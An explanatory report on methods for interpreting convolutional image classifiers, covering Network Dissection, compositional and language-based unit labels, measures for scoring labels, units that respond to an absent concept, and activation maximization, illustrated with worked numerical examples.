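# Unit interpretation and decision explanation in convolutional networks: what each can establish

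## Two questions to ask of a trained image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "ski resort" or "runway". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks. The design dates back to work on reading handwritten ZIP codes in the late 1980s and, according to the chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, remains a cornerstone of computer vision alongside the newer vision transformers. Such a network learns its rules from labelled examples, so its developers can measure how often its labels are right without knowing what those labels are based on. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives as a main reason to look further that high accuracy may come from accidental patterns in the data.

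Researchers study trained networks in two main ways. Some identify what the parts inside a network respond to and give them names people understand. Others take one photograph and one label, and mark the regions of the photograph that contributed to the label. Both approaches require some knowledge of how the network works.

### From pixels to a class score

The network receives a colour photograph as a block of numbers, with three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The networks in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), known as VGG networks, take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

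The first operation on these numbers is convolution, which uses a filter, a small grid of weights. Stanford CS231n's course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the example of a filter 5 pixels wide, 5 high and 3 colours deep, which has 75 weights plus a constant called the bias. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the products and the bias to get a single value. It then shifts the filter and repeats this until it has covered the image. The resulting grid of values, one per position, is the filter's activation map.

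For example, a filter with three weights in a row, 1, 0 and −1, gives 9 − 2 = 7 over pixels of brightness 9, 9 and 2. It gives 0 over 9, 9 and 9, and −7 over 2, 9 and 9. Its output is therefore high wherever a bright area meets a dark one on its right. After the convolution, a function called ReLU replaces each output x with max(0, x), so the 7 stays and the −7 becomes 0. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

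Each filter uses the same weights at every position, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the image is worth detecting in another. Sharing weights also greatly reduces the number of parameters. The first layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest has 96 filters, each applied at 55 by 55 positions. According to the Stanford notes, that layer would need about 105.7 million parameters if each position had separate weights, but with sharing it needs 34,944.

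A layer holds many filters, and each produces its own map. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes these maps together as a cube of activations, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel, or filter. Some writers use "neuron" for a single cell of this cube and others for a whole channel. From here on, "unit" means a whole channel, one learned filter applied at every position.

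The next layer's filters run over the previous layer's maps, each filter covering all the maps at once, so a unit there responds to combinations of the earlier patterns. Between some layers, the network also shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block (max-pooling). Units deeper in the network therefore depend on larger areas of the photograph. Early units typically respond to edges and blobs of colour, and later ones to things like honeycombs or wheels. VGG-16, the version that matters most for what follows, has 13 convolutional layers, and the last has 512 units, each with a 14 by 14 map.

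Three more layers turn those maps into one number per class. In these "fully connected" layers, every output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. The final number for a class c is its class score, S(c). *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes this score as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by dividing exp S(c) by the sum of exp S over all classes. A class's probability can therefore rise either because its own score rises or because the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with scores instead of probabilities in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

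During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's scores with the correct labels and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The labels specify only the final classes. If a unit in a middle layer comes to respond to snow, it does so because that helped reduce the error, or at least did not increase it.

The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel's value changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. Simonyan and colleagues start with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. There the gradient for a pixel is its weight, which is the same for every image. In a network the gradient varies from image to image. Suppose a score were twice the ReLU output of the three-weight filter above. For the pixels 9, 9 and 2 the gradients are 2, 0 and −2, so brightening the left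 pixel slightly raises the score by twice as much. For 2, 9 and 9 the ReLU gives zero, and a tiny change to any pixel leaves it at zero, so all three gradients are zero. Simonyan and colleagues approximate a real network near one photograph as a weighted sum, with the gradients as the weights. The approximation is little use for predicting the effect of large changes, such as removing an object from the scene.

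### The words "interpretation" and "explanation"

Anyone with a network's weights can write out its entire calculation. But ResNet, another popular architecture, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one image, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). The paper distinguishes between completeness and interpretability. An explanation is complete to the extent that it describes the network's operation accurately and lets people anticipate its behaviour in more situations, and interpretable to the extent that people can follow it. The full list of operations is perfectly complete but useless to a reader, and every method in this field gives up some completeness to produce an explanation that people can understand.

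The field's two questions take their names from the distinction Montavon and colleagues drew between interpretation and explanation. They define an interpretation as the mapping of an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into "a domain that the human can make sense of". Images and text are such domains because people can view or read them, but a list of undocumented measurements is not. An explanation is the collection of features, within such a domain, that contributed to the decision on a given example. Their standard example of interpretation is an artificial image that makes the network respond as strongly as possible to a class such as "boat", producing a sort of prototype of that class. Their standard example of explanation is a heatmap that colours the pixels of a real photograph by how much they contributed to the answer "boat".

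The first question is what a good example of a class looks like, and the second is which features of a particular image make it an example. Montavon and colleagues show that narrowing the first question to a single image does not answer the second. One can look for a prototype near that image by adding a penalty for distance from it, but as the penalty grows, the prototype turns into the image itself and no longer carries any information.

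Their use of "interpretation" is narrower than the word suggests. It mainly concerns the units of the top layer, which stand for the output classes. They also said explicitly that they sought a functional understanding, which describes the network's behaviour from outside, and were not trying to explain its inner workings or internal representations. Their definition therefore does not justify claims about what happens in the middle of a network.

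*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies hidden units, which have no training labels. Its method, Network Dissection, matches each unit to a named visual concept. The paper contrasts this method with heatmaps, which address "where" a network looks when it makes a decision, while Network Dissection addresses "what" it is looking for, and why. Earlier work had divided the field in roughly the same way. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes two threads of research coming together, one on what networks or their parts are looking for and one on attribution. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish explaining a network's representation (what information it contains) from explaining its processing (why a given input leads to a given output). They compare the first to studying a program's data structures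 and the second to studying a trace of its execution.

The terminology is confused. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "interpretable" for a model that its designers constrained from the start so that people can follow it, such as a short list of rules. It uses "explaining" for what people do afterwards to a model that nobody can follow, usually by building a second model that imitates it. Rudin thinks the word makes the practice sound better than it is, because an imitation can agree with the original nearly always and still use different features. Her example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could predict the same outcomes from race and give a false account of the original. In Rudin's terms, all the methods for trained networks described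 above, including those for units, are "explaining".

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue from the philosophy of science that neural networks are already explainable. The classification can be deduced from the weights, the input and the rule that the highest output determines the class, and one classical theory of explanation asks for just such a deduction from law-like premises. The deduction is still an explanation even if its complexity makes it hard to understand. Interpretation means turning an explanation into a more understandable one. On this view, heatmaps and pictures of what a unit detects are both interpretations, so the distinction that Montavon and colleagues drew between them no longer holds. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, collect a table of conflicting definitions and add their own, in which an explanation describes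 facts about the model and an interpretation assigns a meaning to that description.

The terminology is still unsettled. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven of fifteen participants thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable, while others clearly distinguished them. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) still describes the terminology as inconsistent.

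This report uses two longer names to avoid most of the confusion. *Unit interpretation* means describing, in terms a person understands, what a unit inside the network responds to. This definition keeps Montavon and colleagues' idea of a mapping into human terms and extends it to hidden units, as in the work of Bau and colleagues. *Decision explanation* means identifying which features of a given input contributed to the network's output for it. Neither name implies that the resulting interpretation or explanation is correct.

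### Five claims, and one photograph

Papers of both kinds support conclusions of quite different strength, often in similar language. It helps to separate five of them:

1. A unit responds to a concept.
2. The network uses that unit for a decision.
3. This decision depended on these pixels.
4. The network relies on a cue across many images.
5. The network computes its answer by certain steps.

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph "ski resort". The photograph shows a broad white ski slope, a line of dark firs, a chalet, and a travel agency's logo in the lower corner.

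Someone inspects the last convolutional layer and finds a unit whose activation map is high over the ski slope in a photograph and low everywhere else. The unit may respond to snow, but "white", "bright", "smooth" and "sloping" fit this one photograph just as well. Before saying that the unit responds to snow, one has to run many other images through the network, including clouds, sand dunes, tablecloths, and snow in blue shadow.

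The unit may still have nothing to do with the label "ski resort". Later layers may give its output almost no weight, or may use it only for "igloo". Bau and colleagues likewise ask whether a unit that activates on trees has a causal role or is only spuriously correlated with them. Answering this requires an intervention such as ablation, which means setting the unit's output to zero and running the network again.

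*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The lowest level is associations, the next is the effects of interventions, and the highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level does not support a claim at the level above. The paper is about language models, and its example is a model that refuses certain requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this does not yet show that the layer computes it. Similarly, the association between the snow unit and snow does not establish what the unit causes in the network, which has to be tested by switching it off.

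Suppose somebody ablates the unit and, over thousands of test photographs, the network gets noticeably worse at recognising ski resorts. That is good evidence that the network uses the unit. But the result is an average, and the photograph with the chalet may be an exception. The firs and the chalet may be enough for the network to give the same label without the snow unit. Ablation also removes the unit's whole map, so it cannot show which pixels mattered. To show that this decision depended on these pixels, one has to change them, for example by painting snow over the logo, and measure how the score changes. This is possible with a classifier because one can run the same network on the photograph before and after the change. The test requires no knowledge of any unit, so the later claims among the five do not always include the earlier ones.

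Suppose that painting over the logo makes the score for "ski resort" collapse. This shows that the network relied on the logo for this photograph, but not that it relies on the logo in general. Most pictures of ski resorts may have no logo, and the network may label them correctly from the snow. Testing for general reliance requires adding the logo to and removing it from a large and varied set of pictures, including some of car parks and beaches. Even if a network does rely on logos across the whole data set, it cannot have used one to classify a photograph that has none.

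A heatmap with a bright spot on the logo would have suggested the same experiment, but it would not have shown how the network used the logo to reach its answer. Rudin illustrates this limitation with a picture of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

The same gap remains even after the large experiment. Suppose the logo raises the probability of "ski resort" in nearly every picture. One network might produce this result with a unit that responds to lettering and adds to the score for "ski resort". Another might have a unit that responds to the logo's particular blue and lowers the scores for "glacier" and "mountain", which raises the probability of "ski resort" after the softmax. The output probabilities of the two networks would change in the same way. Anyone who claims to know the steps has to identify the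 units in between, intervene on them, and show that their effects add up to the change in the output. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 alone holds about 100,000 values for a single photograph. Joshi and colleagues also warn that a successful intervention shows only that changing something there changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, not that it is *the* mechanism.

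## Labelling units by matching them to known concepts

Telling whether a unit responds to snow or to anything white and smooth requires comparing its activation maps with many images in which someone has already marked the snow. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this comparison. It treats each unit as a crude tool for outlining one thing in a photograph and measures how well the unit outlines each concept on a long list. The best match becomes the unit's label. Later methods use the same approach but change the list of concepts or the measure of fit.

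### Network Dissection, step by step

The method needs images whose contents are known pixel by pixel. Bau and colleagues assembled the Broden collection ("broadly and densely labelled") from five existing data sets of scenes, objects, object parts, materials and textures. They used a program to give every pixel one of eleven colour names, merged synonyms, and dropped any label with fewer than ten example images. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report a total of 1,197 concepts in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

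For a unit k, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the values from all positions in all the maps, and find the threshold T that only the top 0.5% of them exceed. Each unit has its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by interpolating between its values.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. The marked pixels are the unit's mask, M(x).
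5. For each concept c, compare the mask with the region L(x) that carries the label c, and add up the results over the whole collection:

   IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

The bars stand for the number of pixels in a region. The sums leave out images with no labels in c's category, because these images may contain unlabelled examples of c, such as a chair that nobody outlined in a photograph from the texture collection. The procedure involves no training or gradients.

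A cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose the mask and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels and overlap on 77 of them. Together they cover 1,923 pixels, so the score is 77/1,923, or just over 0.04. The unit counts as a detector, although 923 of its 1,000 mask pixels lie outside the concept. The overlap is still well above chance. If the concept's pixels make up 0.5% of the collection, a mask scattered at random would put about 5 of its pixels on the concept. A score just above the cut-off is therefore good evidence that the unit is associated with the concept, but the concept is still a poor description of what the unit responds to.

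The score also depends on how common the concept is. If sky fills 10% of all pixels, a mask that covers 0.5% of them and falls entirely on sky will have an IoU of only 0.05. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

A modest IoU can leave out a lot about a unit. One example is unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier, which Bau and colleagues examined in their 2020 paper using a revised version of the method. They took the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, and replaced the hand-made labels with the output of a segmentation model (a network trained to outline things in photographs) that covers 1,825 concepts. The best match for unit 150 was "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0%. The classifier's training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but nothing for airplanes.

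The researchers then used the unit on its own to detect airplanes in ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs. They classified a photograph as an airplane if the unit's peak activation passed 23.4, and reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane photographs classified correctly and the share of other photographs classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%. IoU drops when a unit fires on the tail and misses the wings, or when a coarse 14 by 14 map spills over the airplane's outline, but neither affects the peak activation. Zhou and colleagues report bus and airplane detectors in other networks that outline objects better, with an IoU above 0.25.

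### What people made of the labels

Bau and colleagues checked their labels with paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The units came from AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, which had been trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, raters saw a word or phrase and the 15 image regions that activated the unit most, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the same kind of display. The raters did not know the source of each phrase.

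| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human descriptions accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages apply only to the units in the second column, for which people had already found a description that held up. At conv5, 71% of 194 is about 138 units, a little over half the layer.

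At conv1, Broden's colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units. The breakdown by Zhou and colleagues suggests a similar weakness in higher layers. At conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% of those for texture units, though they accepted 96% of the human descriptions of the same texture units. People could evidently recognise a common pattern that the method could not name. In other cases, people and the method used different words for the same pattern, such as "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines".

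In the 2020 study, the 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours with an IoU of at least 4%. These are counts of distinct concepts, some of which, such as "airplane" and "head", matched several units. Two layers earlier, the units matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25). Random mixtures of the units in one AlexNet layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the individual units did, so the matches are surprisingly specific to individual units.

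A network's training task affects which labels its units receive. Networks trained on scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units.

Zhou and colleagues also retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, and one unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Of the 117 units whose concept changed, 47 kept a similar shape, 31 a similar texture and 18 similar colours. A unit's label can change completely while much of the visual pattern behind it stays the same, so it is risky to assume that a unit labelled "dog" detects the animal when it may detect a white, shaggy surface.

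### Larger vocabularies

Network Dissection can only label units with concepts from its dataset, Broden. If a unit responds to something that people would recognise but Broden lacks, the unit gets a low score or the nearest available label.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combined the Broden labels into logical formulas with AND, OR and NOT. Their beam search starts from single concepts. At each step it joins the ten best formulas so far to further concepts, computes the IoU of every result and keeps the best ten. In a ResNet-18 scene classifier, Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises this to 0.12 and one of ten concepts to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, and excludes football fields. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds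 in general, and "bullring" was the single concept that overlapped most.

Over the whole layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Some of that rise is automatic, because a search over longer formulas also covers the short ones. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 responded to a meaningful combination, while the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. Even a good formula may need a person to interpret it. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the images shared vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

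Several later papers addressed limitations of this method. The earlier formulas describe only a unit's strongest activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into ranges and found a separate formula for each. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin replaced Broden's masks with segmentation models that accept any text description. Beam search can also miss the best formula by discarding the partial formulas that lead to it. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) addresses this problem.

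Another way out is to let the label be ordinary language. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced a method called MILAN that writes a short phrase for each unit. They first showed people the 15 strongest image regions for each of about 20,000 units in seven networks and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each unit, which gave 60,000 descriptions. From these the researchers trained two models. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions E with the phrase d. The other estimates p(d), the probability of that phrase for any unit at all. MILAN chooses the phrase with the highest value of

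log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d).

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost anything. Suppose that "an animal" has a probability of 0.02 given the regions and 0.01 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, the scores are −2.99 and −2.76, so the more specific phrase ranks higher even though people would be less likely to write it.

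Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks whose descriptions they had left out of training. Across four networks, its descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for textual similarity to the human descriptions, while Network Dissection's scored between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN's errors resembled those of image captioners. It labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, gave vague descriptions such as "similar color patterns", or described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

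*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without using human descriptions of them. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a text, so that images and texts that belong together get similar lists. The method first uses CLIP to compute how well each image in an unlabelled set matches each of 20,000 common English words. It then runs the same images through the network under study and averages each activation map to a single number per image. Finally, it gives the unit the word whose pattern of matches across the images is most similar to the unit's pattern of activations. The comparison gives most weight to the images that activate the unit strongly. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took four minutes.

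The final layer of a network is one of the few places where such labels can be checked, because each unit there stands for a known class. For 267 classes of a scene classifier whose names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% and Network Dissection for 44%. Results depended heavily on the vocabulary. On the final layer of an ImageNet network, the average similarity between label and class name, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.53 with the 20,000 common words and 0.97 with a list of the ImageNet class names. Hidden units have no such list, and nobody can tell in advance whether the candidates include the right word.

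Unlike Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect discards information about where in the image a unit fired, because it averages the map. A unit for skis and a unit for snow would therefore be hard to tell apart if skis and snow nearly always appear together. For 500 randomly chosen units, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match in 65.5% of cases.

### How to score a label

What counts as a good match is less obvious than it looks. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared the measures in use, and their starting point is a collection of six photographs: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet" unit is active on the first three and silent on the rest. Recall is the share of the activating images that show the concept. Precision is the share of the images showing the concept that activate the unit. (The names suit the task of predicting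 the unit's activity from the label.)

| Proposed label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU ranks the correct label, "pet", first, because "animal" also has perfect recall and "dog" and "cat" also have perfect precision.

A rater who sees only the images that activate a unit most strongly is measuring recall. Here the rater sees two dogs and a cat, which are all both pets and animals. The photographs of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo would show which label fits better, but the rater never sees them because they don't activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the human ratings of both Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect as measures of recall. Network Dissection chooses its labels by IoU, which does penalise "animal", but the 71% approval at conv5 is little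 evidence of whether the labels are too broad. One remedy is to also show the labeller images that don't activate the unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests this by giving contrasting examples to a model that writes labels, using everyday photographs and images of skin lesions.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for measures in general. Both start with a correct concept and a list of the images that show it. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the entries, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds random images until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too general. A sound measure should give the altered list a lower score. The researchers ran the tests on units in vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of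 units in every test.

Five of the 18 measures passed: IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed the extra-labels test because it did not fall for any unit, and precision failed the missing-labels test because it fell for only 46% of the real units. Most of the other failures have to do with rarity. If a unit is active on 10 images out of 10,000, plain accuracy is 100% with the correct label and still 99.9% when the label also includes ten wrong images, because the unit and the label agree on thousands of images unrelated to either.

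The 85.6% for unit 150 is a balanced accuracy, a measure that failed the extra-labels test. Airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the rule were applied to one photograph from each class and erred equally often on airplanes and other things, it would pick out about 2 airplanes and 144 photographs of other things. The result establishes that airplanes activate the unit more than most things do, but not how much else activates it.

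The researchers consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient. In a second comparison, they used units with a known function to test how reliably each measure ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by IoU at 0.81 and recall at 0.67. Correlation uses the full range of activations, whereas IoU first reduces each activation to high or low.

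Using human raters to measure correlation is expensive because someone has to look at every image in the collection. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate the cost at about $600 for one label of one unit. Raters were also wrong 13% of the time, so for a rare concept, false sightings soon outnumber real ones. The researchers cut the cost about 150-fold by showing raters mainly the images that most affect the result, correcting for that selection afterwards, and weighting the raters' votes by their known error rate. In their large comparison, a method that describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, produced the best labels overall, beating newer methods in which a language model writes the label.

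### Proposing a label and testing it on new images

All the methods so far depend on what a fixed collection of images contains. Image generators can produce test images for any label. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that compares a unit's response to generated pictures of its label with its response to control images. Two methods from 2026 use generated pictures to find or filter labels.

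*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels a unit by repeatedly proposing concepts and testing them. A language model is given a list of concepts with the unit's average response to each, and proposes a new one. If "strawberry" and "cherry" score well, it might propose "red fruit". An image generator then makes five pictures of the new concept, and the unit's average response to them is added to the list for the next round. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts. One unit began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". For 25% of units, the chosen label was not in the starting vocabulary of ImageNet classes.

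On the CoSy benchmark, LINE scored 0.95 on average and CLIP-Dissect 0.84. The score is the area under a curve (AUC), here the probability that a picture of the label activates the unit more than a control image does. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out two problems with this result. First, LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, and LINE's score fell when it was given a different generator, though it stayed ahead. Second, neither of CoSy's two measures passes both of the 2025 tests. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that tests with generated pictures favour labels that are too specific. For example, "black labrador" would score well as a label for a "pet" unit, because every picture of a black labrador would activate that unit.

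Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a test on real photographs. They measured the correlation between a unit's activations and how well each photograph matches the unit's label according to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. LINE again came first overall, with an average correlation of 0.047, against 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. The consistent ranking is reassuring, but the correlations are tiny. Labels that look nearly perfect by another measure account for very little of the variation in the units' activity on this test, at least when SigLIP scores the matches.

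They also did the reverse, using an image editor to remove the labelled object from real photographs. When the volcano or the steam train was removed, the corresponding units' activations fell almost to zero. In some cases the editor failed to remove the object or left artifacts, so it is unclear whether the label or the editing is at fault.

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) label only units whose strongest activations are far above their median. For each unit, they take the 20 images that activate it most strongly, crop them to the region that activates it, sort the crops into groups, and use CLIP to propose two labels for each group. They then test each label on pictures generated for it. The label's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one unit, "curly dense coat" had an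 activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26, although both labels came from images that activated the unit strongly.

On a ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. Part of the gap comes from selection, because Ji and colleagues discard labels with below-average rates and then recompute the average. Without the verification step, the figure was 73%. The activation rate is also a form of precision, so it has the same weakness for narrow labels. The rate dropped to 75% on satellite images, which look unlike most of the images used to train an image generator.

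### Units that respond to an absence

Every method described so far looks for something present in the images that activate a unit. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies units whose activation rises when a concept is absent. It defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept to that image lowers the unit's activation.

A unit can have a positive weight from an earlier unit that detects one thing and a negative weight from another that detects something else. Suppose its output is max(0, a − b), where a is the response to a Border Collie's coat and b is the response to the face of another breed, the Leonberger. A photograph of a Border Collie with a = 5 and b = 0 gives an output of 5. If the photograph also shows a Leonberger, with b = 4, the output falls to 1. The images that most strongly activate this unit all show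 Border Collies, so a labelling method will label it a Border Collie detector. That label is correct but omits the fact that Leonberger faces suppress the unit.

To see how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 most activating images for each unit in the last layer before the classifier and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The patch covers about a twentieth of a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen from the image regions that activate the unit least. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with a random patch and to 0.03 with a chosen one. For several units that matter for identifying a particular breed of dog, the suppressing patches showed a similar breed.

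The NOT in a compositional label does not cover these cases. In "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", it means only that the unit's mask rarely overlaps the blue regions. A unit that ignores blue could produce the same pattern if the non-blue water in the collection happened to share some other feature. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that Mu and Andreas's method had marked with NOT, the units' activation in VGG19 was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.53 they measured with random patches.

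### From a label to a claim about the network

A good label supports the first of the five claims set out earlier, that a unit responds to a concept. The strength of that support depends on how the label was tested. IoU and correlation over a collection of photographs measure association. If all the snow in the collection lies on slopes, "snow" and "slope" may score about the same. Generated pictures and edited photographs are interventions on the input and can separate the two concepts if the software can draw a slope without snow. Even then, the label may leave out what suppresses the unit.

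None of these tests measures what later layers do with the unit's output, which they may ignore. A unit label therefore does not support the second claim, that the network uses the unit, or the third and fourth, which concern the network's answers. The fifth claim, an account of the steps by which the network computes its answer, does need labels, because without them it would be a list of numbered units. But mistakes in the labels would also be mistakes in the account. If it called unit 106 "bullring", it would be wrong about that step even if every experiment on the unit had gone as predicted.

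## Generating images that a unit responds to

People can judge what a unit responds to by looking at images that activate it instead of reading a label. The usual way to compute such images is activation maximization, also called feature visualization. Unlike training, it keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts an image. It starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel, and changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the activation. After hundreds or thousands of these steps, the image may show stripes, fur or a wheel.

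A generated image can increase a unit's activation at one position, the unit's average activation over its whole map, or a class score. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by increasing class scores than by increasing class probabilities.

### Keeping the picture recognisable

Without a limit, the procedure could keep raising the activation by making the pixel values more and more extreme. Montavon and colleagues therefore start with an objective that includes a penalty. For a class c, the procedure looks for the image x that maximises

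log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖².

The first term is the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the class. ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, with mid-grey counted as zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

For example, the three-weight filter from earlier (1, 0, −1) outputs x₁ − x₃ before the ReLU. With λ = ½, the best pixel values are 1, 0 and −1, which give a bright pixel, a grey one and a dark one. This is the pattern that the filter detects. For units deeper in a network, the best image can't be calculated directly like this, so the algorithm has to improve an image step by step and may stop at a local maximum.

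With only this penalty, pictures of a class are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour. With no constraint, they can be unrecognisable. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives the example of an image computed for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but people see only fine-grained noise. Such images are related to adversarial examples, which are photographs changed slightly so that a network gives them a different label, such as "ostrich" for a school bus.

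To get more natural pictures, one can replace the penalty with a model of natural images, p(x), which estimates how probable an image is. The objective becomes

log p(c | x) + log p(x).

By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x | c) plus a constant. If both models are accurate, the procedure therefore finds the most probable image of the class.

Good models of p(x) are hard to build for photographs, so a third version uses a generator g, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The procedure searches for the code z that maximises

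log p(c | g(z)) − λ‖z‖².

The penalty now favours codes that are common in random sampling, though a common code does not always produce a typical image. Montavon and colleagues compared the three versions on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network classified all the resulting images with full certainty, but only the versions with an image model or a generator produced sharp, realistic digits.

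A more realistic picture can reveal less about the network. If the preference for natural images is too weak, the procedure can settle on an image that is far from any real example and does not represent the class. If it is too strong, the procedure mostly maximises p(x), and the picture shows what photographs look like regardless of what the network has learned. Suppose a network recognises ski resorts by a travel agency's logo. A strong image model would tend to produce a slope, firs and a chalet, because ski resorts look like that, and the logo might never appear.

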